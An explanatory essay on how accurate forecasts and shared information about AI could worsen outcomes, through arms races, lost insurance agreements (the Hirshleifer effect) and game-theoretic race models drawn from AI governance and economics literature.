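# Ways improved collective reasoning could backfire during the AI transition

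## What it would mean for better reasoning to backfire

Collective reasoning is how a society or group finds out what is true and decides what to do. It includes science, journalism, intelligence agencies, elections, prediction markets and, increasingly, the AI systems that people consult. Many people who worry about advanced AI hope to improve collective reasoning, which much of the literature calls "epistemics". A smaller number have asked whether an improvement could work exactly as intended and still leave the world worse off.

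Suppose a forecasting service with an excellent record correctly predicts that whichever state leads in AI ten years from now will dominate the others militarily and economically. Every government reads the forecast, believes it, and knows that its rivals have read it too. Each government now has good reason to spend more on AI and to expect its rivals to do the same. A year of extra safety testing, which seemed like a minor delay last month, starts to look like a year's head start for a rival. If the rushed systems then cause a disaster, a forecast that was accurate, honestly made and correctly understood will have been among the causes.

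Parts of this scenario are already in the news. In October 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". In November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article in the trade publication Defense One, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

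Unlike with the imaginary forecast, nobody yet knows whether the real ones are accurate. Adam Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in all fields) would transform geopolitics. But he says that superintelligence is not a given, and that it is difficult to estimate how and when new capabilities will emerge. Better forecasting would reduce that difficulty.

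### Why people want better collective reasoning now

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most economically and strategically important work. The case for better reasoning rests on how many hard decisions people may face during it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list challenges including AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power, the moral status of digital minds and the disruption of people's ability to work out what is true. They argue that some of these arise before anyone could hand them over to a trustworthy superintelligence. In *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Forethought, the research group that also published that paper, compares humanity's present course to opening the airlock on an unknown planet without checking for air, which the crew could survive only by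 luck. Forethought proposes a range of reasoning tools, meaning products or practices that improve collective reasoning, such as an AI forecaster, a claim checker or a public evaluation of what AI models can do. It argues that people with such tools might still fail, but because the problems were too hard rather than through "unforced errors".

### A tool that fails and a tool that succeeds

*How might better collective decision-making backfire?* (Drescher, 2020) is one of the more careful statements of the opposite worry. Dawn Drescher posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, after starting a project to help communities make good decisions together. The project aimed chiefly to make it easier to collaborate on probabilistic models where data are lacking. Before putting in a lot of work, Drescher wanted to know whether the goal was "robustly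 beneficial", meaning beneficial across many plausible worldviews and futures, and morally cooperative. Drescher's intuition was that it is about as robustly positive as a goal can be, and Drescher asked readers for reasons to doubt that.

Drescher wanted cases in which a tool for collective reasoning achieves its goal and causes harm by doing so, and included a mild counterexample to mark the boundary. People who pool their judgements have to put them into words or numbers. A gifted negotiator may know what to do in the room but be unable to explain it, so the pooled model loses that knowledge. This is a real problem, but it falls outside Drescher's category because the tool has missed its goal.

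One such case is a game that Drescher borrows from a paper by Soares and Fallenstein on decision theory. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars; if they add up to more, both receive nothing. One player is human and the other is a machine that can predict the human perfectly. The human reasons that the machine will foresee any choice and adapt to it, and so writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, its best reply. The human leaves with nine dollars and the machine with one. The human could exploit the machine only because its prediction was flawless, since writing 9 against an opponent who couldn't predict it would have been reckless.

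The two players in the game still collect the full ten dollars between them, so better prediction hurt only the player who had it. The example of the forecast that starts a race involves a stronger claim, because everyone may end up worse off.

Two imaginary forecasters show the difference between bad reasoning causing harm and better reasoning backfiring. The first is overconfident. It gives a 95% chance that superintelligence will arrive within two years, but only about 60% of the events to which it gives 95% happen. Governments believe it, panic, and cut safety testing. The second is well calibrated, so events to which it gives 60% happen about 60% of the time. It gives a 60% chance that superintelligence will arrive within two years. Governments believe this too, decide that 60% is high enough to act on, and cut safety testing.

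The two episodes look the same from outside, but they differ in whether a more accurate forecaster would have prevented the harm. Greater accuracy might have prevented it in the overconfident forecaster's case, so that forecaster's builders know what to work on. The calibrated forecaster has no error to correct, and more accuracy might make matters worse by leading governments to trust it more. Any remedy has to come from elsewhere, such as the other information that arrives with the forecast or the agreements governments are able to make. Only the calibrated forecaster backfires in the strict sense, in which a reasoning improvement works as intended and makes the outcome worse.

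Not every case sorts so easily. Another participant in Drescher's thread, who writes as "rorty", points out that as the best-known option becomes easier to find, fewer people try anything unusual, and best practice itself advances more slowly. Every organisation that adopts the tool makes better decisions this year. The whole field may know less in twenty years than it otherwise would have. Whether the tool succeeded depends on whose reasoning one measures and over what period. The sensible convention is probably to judge a tool by what it was for: if it improved the judgements that it aimed to improve, and the damage came through that improvement, it belongs with the backfires. (rorty, for what it is worth, still thought the project very positive on net.)

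In the post, Drescher also advises finding out how to avoid the bad outcome without sacrificing all of the project's benefits, rather than giving up because the project might backfire.

### Sign uncertainty and information hazards

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad. It differs from uncertainty about size, such as when an aid agency doesn't know whether a vaccination campaign will save a thousand lives or fifty thousand. The blog post *What I want from long-termists* (2022) gives an example of sign uncertainty from AI policy, in which a successful effort to slow AI development in the United States might allow an unrestrained Chinese system to come first.

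Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sees the same problem in alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. *Quotes*, a compilation on backfire risks in AI safety, includes his remarks that such research could draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or give them a false sense of security. In the same compilation, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a wider conflict, in which many measures against losing control of AI put the technology under fewer people's control, which raises the danger that those people will abuse it. Similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

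Whether a policy seems worth having can depend on how likely one thinks losing control is. A hypothetical policy might halve that chance but add 5 percentage points of risk from concentrated power. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and the chance of losing control is *p* per cent, the policy changes total risk by 5 − *p*/2 points. Someone who believes that *p* is 50 would expect the policy to cut total risk by 20 points, while someone who believes that *p* is 0.1 would expect it to raise total risk by almost 5. The policy reduces total risk only if *p* is above 10, and informed people's estimates range from well below that to well above it.

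People disagree about how much despair this justifies. *Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to say whether an intervention against existential AI risk is positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary judgment. A participant in the forum discussion *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* makes a related point: a person may hold a very wide range of estimates centred on a good outcome, learn of one new consideration, and end with an equally wide range centred on a bad one. That is some evidence that the original verdict depended on arbitrary choices about considerations nobody had yet thought of. Both points have force, but neither shows that the sign is always unknowable. In the invented policy above, someone who could establish that *p* was well over 10 would know the sign without knowing *p* exactly. The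 harder problem is that people would also dispute the policy's other numbers.

An information hazard is a narrower concept, which Nick Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excludes false information, much as Drescher excludes tools that fail. The information need not be secret or detailed. Merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. Drawing attention to a potent idea can add to the danger even when the idea is already published, so a forecast that uses only public sources can be hazardous.

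An information hazard is only a risk, and most useful information carries some risk. Bostrom's paper catalogues these hazards, but he explicitly leaves open how common and serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. To show that a reasoning tool backfires, it is therefore not enough to show that it creates an information hazard. The harms must also exceed what people gain from being better informed.

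### Value, position and risk

A government trying to understand AI better can learn three different things, and it may well learn one without the others.

*Strategic value* is the military, economic and political advantage that an actor expects from leading in AI. The forecast in the opening example concerned only this, and Clayton's remark about not being first is also a judgement of it. Think tanks study it directly. For example, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power through artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

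*Relative position* is how far an actor is ahead of or behind its rivals. Clayton was talking about relative position when he named Russia, Iran and North Korea, besides China, as countries with significant technical capabilities in AI and said "We need to stay ahead of them" (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). Governments may know less about their relative position than their confidence suggests, because, as Segal notes, insight into the strengths and weaknesses of new models lies mainly with the companies that make them.

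*Risk* is the chance and severity of harm from the technology itself, through accidents, misuse or loss of control. It is also on the Super Intelligence Force's agenda. Asianet Newsable reported that, after the force's first meeting, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology was to carry out a risk study with outside experts. Such a study starts with little agreement, as Wiblin's range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 illustrates.

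The division matters because the three kinds of knowledge give a government reasons to act differently. News that AI is worth more than anyone thought is, on its face, a reason to hurry. News that a hurried system would probably escape its builder's control is a reason to slow down, even for a state that cares only about itself. The effect of news about position is less clear, since it may depend on how wide the gap turns out to be. If the opening forecast had included an equally accurate and trusted finding about loss of control, the ministers would have faced a different decision. So the effect of a reasoning tool may depend less on how much people learn from it than on which of the three kinds of knowledge they gain, and in what order.

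A finding can fall into more than one category. Grid operators would treat an evaluation showing that a model can break into power grids as evidence of risk. A general might treat it as evidence of value, and also of position if the model belongs to a rival. Policy mixes the aims too. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter on AI research, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND that would have the United States secure geopolitical advantage and also ensure humanity's survival "with agency" through the transition to superintelligence. Its recommendations include giving decision-makers more information to help them think about AI. The information they received would affect which of the two aims they served.

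Five mechanisms could turn a success in collective reasoning into a worse outcome:

- Races: accurate news about value or position persuades developers or states to give up safety for speed.
- Faster development: better reasoning helps the people who build AI along with everyone else, and dangerous systems arrive sooner. Bostrom describes a military version, in which a leading state's discoveries leak so quickly that faster research does not widen its lead and only brings both sides sooner to more destructive weapons.
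- Wrong consensus: a tool that corrects many individual mistakes leaves its users with the same remaining ones.
- Lock-in: a confident mistake, or a single way of making decisions, becomes very hard to change.
- Empowerment of the wrong actors: a tool that helps any group to reach its goals also helps groups with bad ones. Drescher suspects that unscrupulous people might gain more than others, since they can choose from every method that an ethical person would use and from all the rest.

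## Why true information can leave everyone worse off

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, under a few assumptions, that someone who decides alone should never refuse free information. Among rational people, better information can do harm only where one of those assumptions fails, and they fail easily once other people are involved.

### One decision-maker

Suppose a company must either release an AI model or scrap it, and no rival is affected. The model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous fault. Releasing a sound model is worth 10, releasing a faulty one −50, and scrapping the model 0. The expected value of release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the company should scrap it.

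If a free test always detected the fault, the company would release the model whenever it passed, which would happen 80% of the time, so the company's expected value would rise from 0 to 8. A test that missed half of all faults would still raise it to 3. If the test missed nine faults in ten, releasing a model that passed would again lose money on average, so the company would ignore the test, scrap the model and be no worse off than before.

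Good's proof rests on this freedom to ignore the result. If the company does what it would have done anyway, then its average value across all possible results is the same as if it had never looked. Picking the best act for each result must do at least as well. If *e* stands for a possible result, *a* for an available act and EU for expected utility, then:

Σ P(*e*) · max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*) = max EU(*a*)

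Each maximum is over acts. The left side is the value of looking before deciding, and the right side is the value of deciding without looking. The guarantee holds only on average, since a faulty model may still pass a weak test and leave the company worse off than if it had not run one.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. David Blackwell, another statistician, showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could imitate the second source by garbling the first. For example, a forecaster who gives the chance of rain as a percentage is at least as useful as one who says only whether it is above half, because anyone with the percentage can work out the cruder answer.

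Good's theorem assumes that the information is free, that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and revises their beliefs by the rules of probability, and that getting the information doesn't change what the available acts would lead to. On the traditional view, as Wheeler describes it, free information can never hurt, and the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" and questions what the proof presupposes. The disagreement may be partly about what to count as a cost, but either way the theorem doesn't guarantee that information is harmless when getting it changes how other people behave.

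### When other people react

A bank clerk who secretly learns the vault combination loses nothing. But if robbers find out that the clerk knows it, they have a reason to kidnap the clerk. The clerk knows the same thing in both cases, and only the robbers' beliefs differ.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, made this distinction precise. Economists had observed that giving one player more information could lower that player's payoff in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own choice. Neyman objected that they were comparing two different games. He placed both inside one larger game of incomplete information and proved that a player who alone becomes better informed, without the others knowing, can't be worse off at equilibrium. This result is less reassuring for anyone building tools for a whole society, because a government that relies on a famous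 public forecaster can hardly hide the fact.

In the number game, a perfect predictor ends up with one dollar because the other player knows about its foresight. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe the general pattern, in which moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first move. They also prove that almost every game can have a negative marginal value of information unless one restricts how the game may change. This means that some small change would hurt a player, though a typical change might not.

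Better-informed people may also get worse advice. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies games in which a sender chooses a message and a receiver acts on it. If the sender's messages stayed the same, Good's theorem would apply, and the receiver couldn't lose by learning some facts beforehand. But the sender may respond by changing the messages, and Whitmeyer proves that fact-finding can then hurt the receiver, even in some games with only three states of the world, three actions and two messages.

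### The Hirshleifer effect

In these cases the harm falls on one player. The economist Jack Hirshleifer asked what information is worth to a whole community.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined identical people who own claims to future corn. Each will get 200 units if the future is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims, but they can't store corn or grow more. If only one person learned that the good future was coming, they could sell their claims on the bad future, buy more on the good one, and end up with about 333 units. If everyone learned it, prices would adjust at once and everyone would still end up with 200. The community should therefore pay nothing for the news, even though each member would pay well to be the only one to hear it.

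News can leave people worse off than no news when they face different risks and want to insure one another. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a lead in AI worth 100 units of wealth, and the loser gets nothing. Each state's utility is the square root of its wealth, so the first few units matter much more than the last few. If they agree to share, each receives 50 units whoever wins, for a utility of about 7.07. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility of 5, so both should agree to share.

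Now suppose accurate news reveals the winner before the two states sign their agreement to share. The winner gets 10 by refusing and 7.07 by sharing, so it refuses. The loser would sign but has nothing to offer. Judged before either state knows who will win, each state's expected utility has fallen from 7.07 to 5. At that point both states, including the eventual winner, would have voted to delay the news until after the signing. The same news would do no harm a day after the signing, provided the agreement held.

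Even a suspicion of private knowledge can weaken the deal. Suppose one state may have secretly learned who will win. It would refuse to sign if it knew it was going to win, so its willingness to sign is evidence that its rival will win. In this example, the rival should accept an even split if it puts the chance of secret knowledge below about 59%, and refuse if it puts the chance higher.

Information also has benefits that these examples leave out. In a second model, Hirshleifer lets people invest some of their present corn, and public news then has social value because it stops them from investing for the wrong future. Real news about AI would probably both improve plans and destroy insurance. In the two-state example, better plans would have to double the winner's prize, to 200 units, to bring each state's expected utility without a deal back to 7.07.

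### Agreements made before anyone knows who will lead

Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, he argued that it is good to start collaborating early, while people don't know who will benefit most from it. He also thought this would be hard, because few people yet recognised the project as important. He suggested that a good early step might be to promote a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

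Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the more developers expect to share in the benefits even if they lose, the less reason they have to put speed before safety. So if the Hirshleifer effect prevents rivals from agreeing to share the benefits, they lose the insurance the agreement would have given them, and everyone else may be in more danger. Bostrom adds that a policy of openness can't serve as a credible commitment if the developer can reverse it later.

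Even uncertain news about the likely winner can do damage, though less than certain news would. If a forecast gives one state an 80% chance of winning, that state expects a utility of 8 without a deal, so it will reject an even split but accept anything above 64 units. Its rival expects a utility of 2 and will accept anything above 4 units. That leaves 32 units to bargain over, compared with 50 at even odds.

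Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a case with higher stakes. In it, either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1 unit. Both have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. The table shows the share of the resources left over after each side receives just enough to prefer a deal.

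| Favourite's chance of winning | Square-root example | Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 18% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 2% | 8.8% |

The favourite stops accepting an even split when its chance of winning reaches about 71% in the square-root example and about 92% in Forethought's example. Both sides would still accept some unequal deal until the winner is certain, but the gains from it shrink as the favourite's chance rises.

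Waiting for news that might make the odds more even doesn't help on average. Suppose the favourite has a 95% chance of winning, and a coming report is equally likely to move that to 90% or to almost 100%. In Forethought's example, the share left to bargain over is 36.9% today. After the report it will be either 60.2% or nearly zero, which averages about 30%. Forethought proves that waiting doesn't help on average from any starting odds, provided both sides share the same information and reason correctly. If the favourite is tempted to hold out, its rival can offer it a larger share today out of the gains that delay would destroy.

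This argument depends on diminishing returns. Bostrom notes that if returns diminish, getting some share of a future civilisation's resources instead of none matters far more than getting a large share instead of a small one. But *Superintelligence 28* cautions that returns may diminish less in future, for example if resources can buy more time rather than entertainments nobody has time for. If utility equalled wealth, sharing and gambling would each give both states an expected utility of 50, and news of the winner would not make either worse off on average. A government that cared mainly about dominating its rival might even prefer the gamble.

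A deal made in ignorance also has to hold once the parties learn more. If a state becomes confident that it could take almost everything by cheating, it has a strong reason to cheat, and no higher power can stop it. Forethought suggests keeping the two sides' growth in balance, so that no single act of cheating is decisive, or having AI systems enforce the terms. It is unsure whether any of this would work, but is "more hopeful than not".

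A more modest option is a deal that expires after a set period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks the review arguably made the treaty feasible. The drawback is that whichever side is stronger at the review can demand better terms, so both sides may race to be the stronger one.

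Knowing too little can also leave people worse off. In the 1990s, Russia's government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. They needed to know more about what the vouchers were worth. Forethought cites the sales as a warning about early deals over future resources.

Knowing the prize's strategic value and knowing who is ahead can therefore have opposite effects on a deal. Suppose that each of the two states loses 5 units by negotiating, and that signing is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 20 units. States that wrongly think it is worth 10 won't negotiate. Learning that it is really worth 100 would persuade them to start, but then learning who will win would make them stop. The best time to sign is when both sides understand the stakes and neither can tell who is ahead. A forecasting tool that improves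 on both questions at once might shorten that period or eliminate it.

### When interests align

Shared information is much safer among people who want the same thing. Suppose two fire crews must both reach a fire to put it out, and it is equally likely to be on the north ridge or the south. They succeed half the time if they pick a ridge together at random, but they can succeed every time if a lookout tells them both where the fire is, and neither crew has a reason to use that information against the other.

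*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) proves a general version of this. If, with the fuller information, a single combination of payoffs is best for every player at once, then some equilibrium achieves it, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that people will find it. Two crews with a better map may still drive to different meeting points, and people sometimes give a public signal more weight than it deserves.

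*Positive value of information in games* also contains a partial converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which the players disagree about which outcome is best, there is a game with those payoffs in which at least one player would do better if the players knew less. Information can still help when interests conflict. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003), for example, identified some classes of industries in which public information has positive value and others in which it has negative value.

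New information also can't hurt both sides when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. It can leave everyone worse off only if the players have something to gain together and learning more gives them a reason to abandon it.

In the two-state example, the harm from early news depends heavily on how much the states' interests conflict. Suppose some of the winner's benefits reach the loser anyway, perhaps through trade or cheaper medicines. If the loser gets nothing, early news lowers each state's expected utility by 2.07. If the loser gets 10 of the 100 units of benefit, the drop is 0.75, almost two-thirds smaller. At 25 units it is 0.24, and at 50 it is zero. Bostrom's suggestions for aligning developers' incentives include cross-holdings of stock and joint research ventures. These could give a losing developer a share of the winner's benefits, and rivals could arrange them before anyone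 can forecast the winner.

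## How knowledge of who is ahead changes a race

News about who is ahead can change how carefully rivals work, even when they have no deal to lose. A laboratory that learns its competitor is a week behind may skip a week of testing. If it learns that it leads by a year, it may decide it has time for every test. Whether publishing the standings makes a race more dangerous depends on how often laboratories learn that the race is close rather than that they have a long lead, and on how much a small lead is worth.

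### A race that the smallest lead decides

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presents a model that much later work takes as its starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

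Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and another has 1.0. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, the first wins 0.4 to 0.2. The second could overtake it by cutting its safety to just under 0.6. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. If µ is 10, going from full safety to none moves a team only a tenth of the distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 0.5, cutting safety can outweigh any difference in capability.

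A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's safe win would be. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium when the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's.

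Take the condition in which nobody knows anything, with *n* teams. They are all in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth *s* to the team and a loss is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

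*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ/(*en*) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team's recklessness harms it only if it wins, and a weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless. A strong team expects to win, so it is more careful. In equilibrium, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The risk is highest when every team happens to be weak.

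When everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the runner-up must accept a level just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before the runner-up would want to overtake it. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk.

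The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams in two sample cases.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the case with fierce rivals (µ = 2, *e* = 1), public knowledge makes a quarter of all races perfectly safe, because the leader in those races is at least 1 ahead. The risk averages about 56% in the other three-quarters, so the overall risk is 42%.

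In the other case, capability matters little and the rivals are less hostile. The winner's capability averages only 1/3, and a team with that capability that knows only its own would choose a safety level of about 0.22. The gap between the teams averages 1/6, but because enmity is lower, a publicly known gap of that size leads to a safety level of 0.33. Public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge here, though ignorance is safer than either.

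Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest in every case they modelled. At maximum enmity, public knowledge was always riskier than private knowledge, and the relative difference grows as capability matters more. With two teams, the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at its maximum of 1, the risk is 0% with ignorance, 5% with private knowledge and 19% with public knowledge. Private knowledge is very dangerous only when both teams are weak, while public knowledge is dangerous whenever they are close in capability, which happens more often.

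Extra competitors can affect the risk more than information does. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the table's first case become 60%, 67% and 67%. Under private knowledge, however, more teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds in a different model that, above a certain number of firms, each one races even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for it.

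Complete ignorance may no longer be a realistic assumption. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it came close to describing AI research, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. A company that regularly tests its own models on demanding tasks presumably knows more than that. A public evaluation would then turn private knowledge into public knowledge, a change that has opposite effects in the two cases in the table.

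### The trouble with a photo finish

In the 2013 model, the team that is ahead wins for certain, however small its lead. Two teams that know they are exactly equal therefore take no precautions, and disaster is certain. This holds even if their enmity is only 0.01, meaning that each values the other's safe success at 99% of its own. At any shared level of safety, either team could turn an even chance of winning into a certainty by reducing its safety slightly, and the other would then do the same.

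Critics argue that this jump in the chance of winning, rather than knowledge itself, makes information look so dangerous. Hiding capabilities helps in the model because it makes the jump less abrupt. In reality, luck in research may already do that, and a company that comes second can still sell its product. If so, a little more information about rivals might do no harm.

A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, gives another reason for restraint. A developer may think an enemy's victory would serve its values better than an accident on either side, and so decide that extra speed isn't worth the danger. The 2013 model allows for this, because a team with any enmity below 1 prefers a rival's success to a disaster, but the jump outweighs that preference when the teams are level.

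A race can be all-or-nothing because the smallest lead decides who wins, or because the winner takes everything. Reducing enmity softens only the second condition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets both vary. In its model, the frontrunner's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate that depends on technological uncertainty, and a country that loses safely keeps whatever the winner's advantage doesn't take from it. As the uncertainty approaches zero, the smallest lead again guarantees a win.

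### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested how much the photo finish matters. Their article, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, keeps most of the earlier set-up but lets chance into the contest. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with this probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

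The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is zero, each state is equally likely to win, whatever its performance. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one. Suppose a state gives up a tenth of its safety while an equally capable rival stays fully safe. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to more than 99% if *m* is 50.

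Luck makes the strange result about equal rivals disappear. For two states that know they are equally capable, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(*me*), capped at 1. At an enmity (*e*) of 0.9, they take every precaution when *m* is 2, but run a 63% risk of disaster when *m* is 6 and an 89% risk when *m* is 20. They still have a reason to cut corners in a decisive race, but in a race that depends mostly on luck they would be risking disaster for very little gain.

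States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated both effects together, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capability, was the most dangerous condition when decisiveness was below about 6, and public knowledge was the most dangerous above that level. As decisiveness falls, luck becomes more important, and close rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. A state that knows only that its own capability is low is slower to stop taking risks.

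Six is a fairly high threshold. At that level, a state that abandoned safety altogether would beat an equally capable and fully careful rival 99.8% of the time. The threshold would be different for other values of µ and enmity. In this example, the danger of publicity also doesn't keep growing with decisiveness. With the same µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is private or public.

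In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. That is right about making private knowledge public, but it leaves out the effect of each state learning its own capability in the first place. They also prove that the race is at least as safe when states know nothing as when each knows only its own capability. So a tool that helped every state assess itself might raise the risk, and then publishing the assessments might lower it again. In the summary, they also point out that leading AI laboratories had regularly published their results while continuing to invest in safety, which the first model would not predict.

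The model so far assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In a real race, the loser might run dangerous tests before the winner finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. Caution still slows each state down as much as before, but it now does less to make that state's own victory safe, so each state chooses less of it. In the first case in the table, two ignorant teams took no risk. If the winner's and the loser's precautions counted equally, each team would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%.

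Unless enmity is at its maximum, the weakest states become more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. The overall risk still rises, because fairly strong states then become the most reckless, and they are more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can also cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable competitors and less to the stragglers.

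### When rivals can watch and respond

Both models reduce the race to a single choice of safety level. A developer that can see its rival's progress from month to month might also slow down on the condition that its rival does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, regardless of how fast the firms move. When the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

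In one of the paper's examples, a firm has a small lead and has just reached the limit of what is safe. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader races at once, because doing so is worth 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the rival catches up. If the rival would keep to the safe pace once the two were level, the leader does better to slow down and let it catch up. Being level was the most dangerous position in the 2013 model, but in this model joint restraint can begin there, because a firm that breaks away can no longer expect its rival to stand still.

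Secrecy makes that restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm deploys a new capability six months after building it, and rivals learn about it only then. If safety knowledge advances half as fast as a firm can develop capabilities at full speed, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough, and both may still end up racing however short it is. If the danger is low, even full openness won't sustain restraint, because firms gain more from racing than from mutual caution.

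Openness can also backfire by making each firm wait for the other to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops developing can't start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If firms are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Even faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile again, because the rival will follow quickly.

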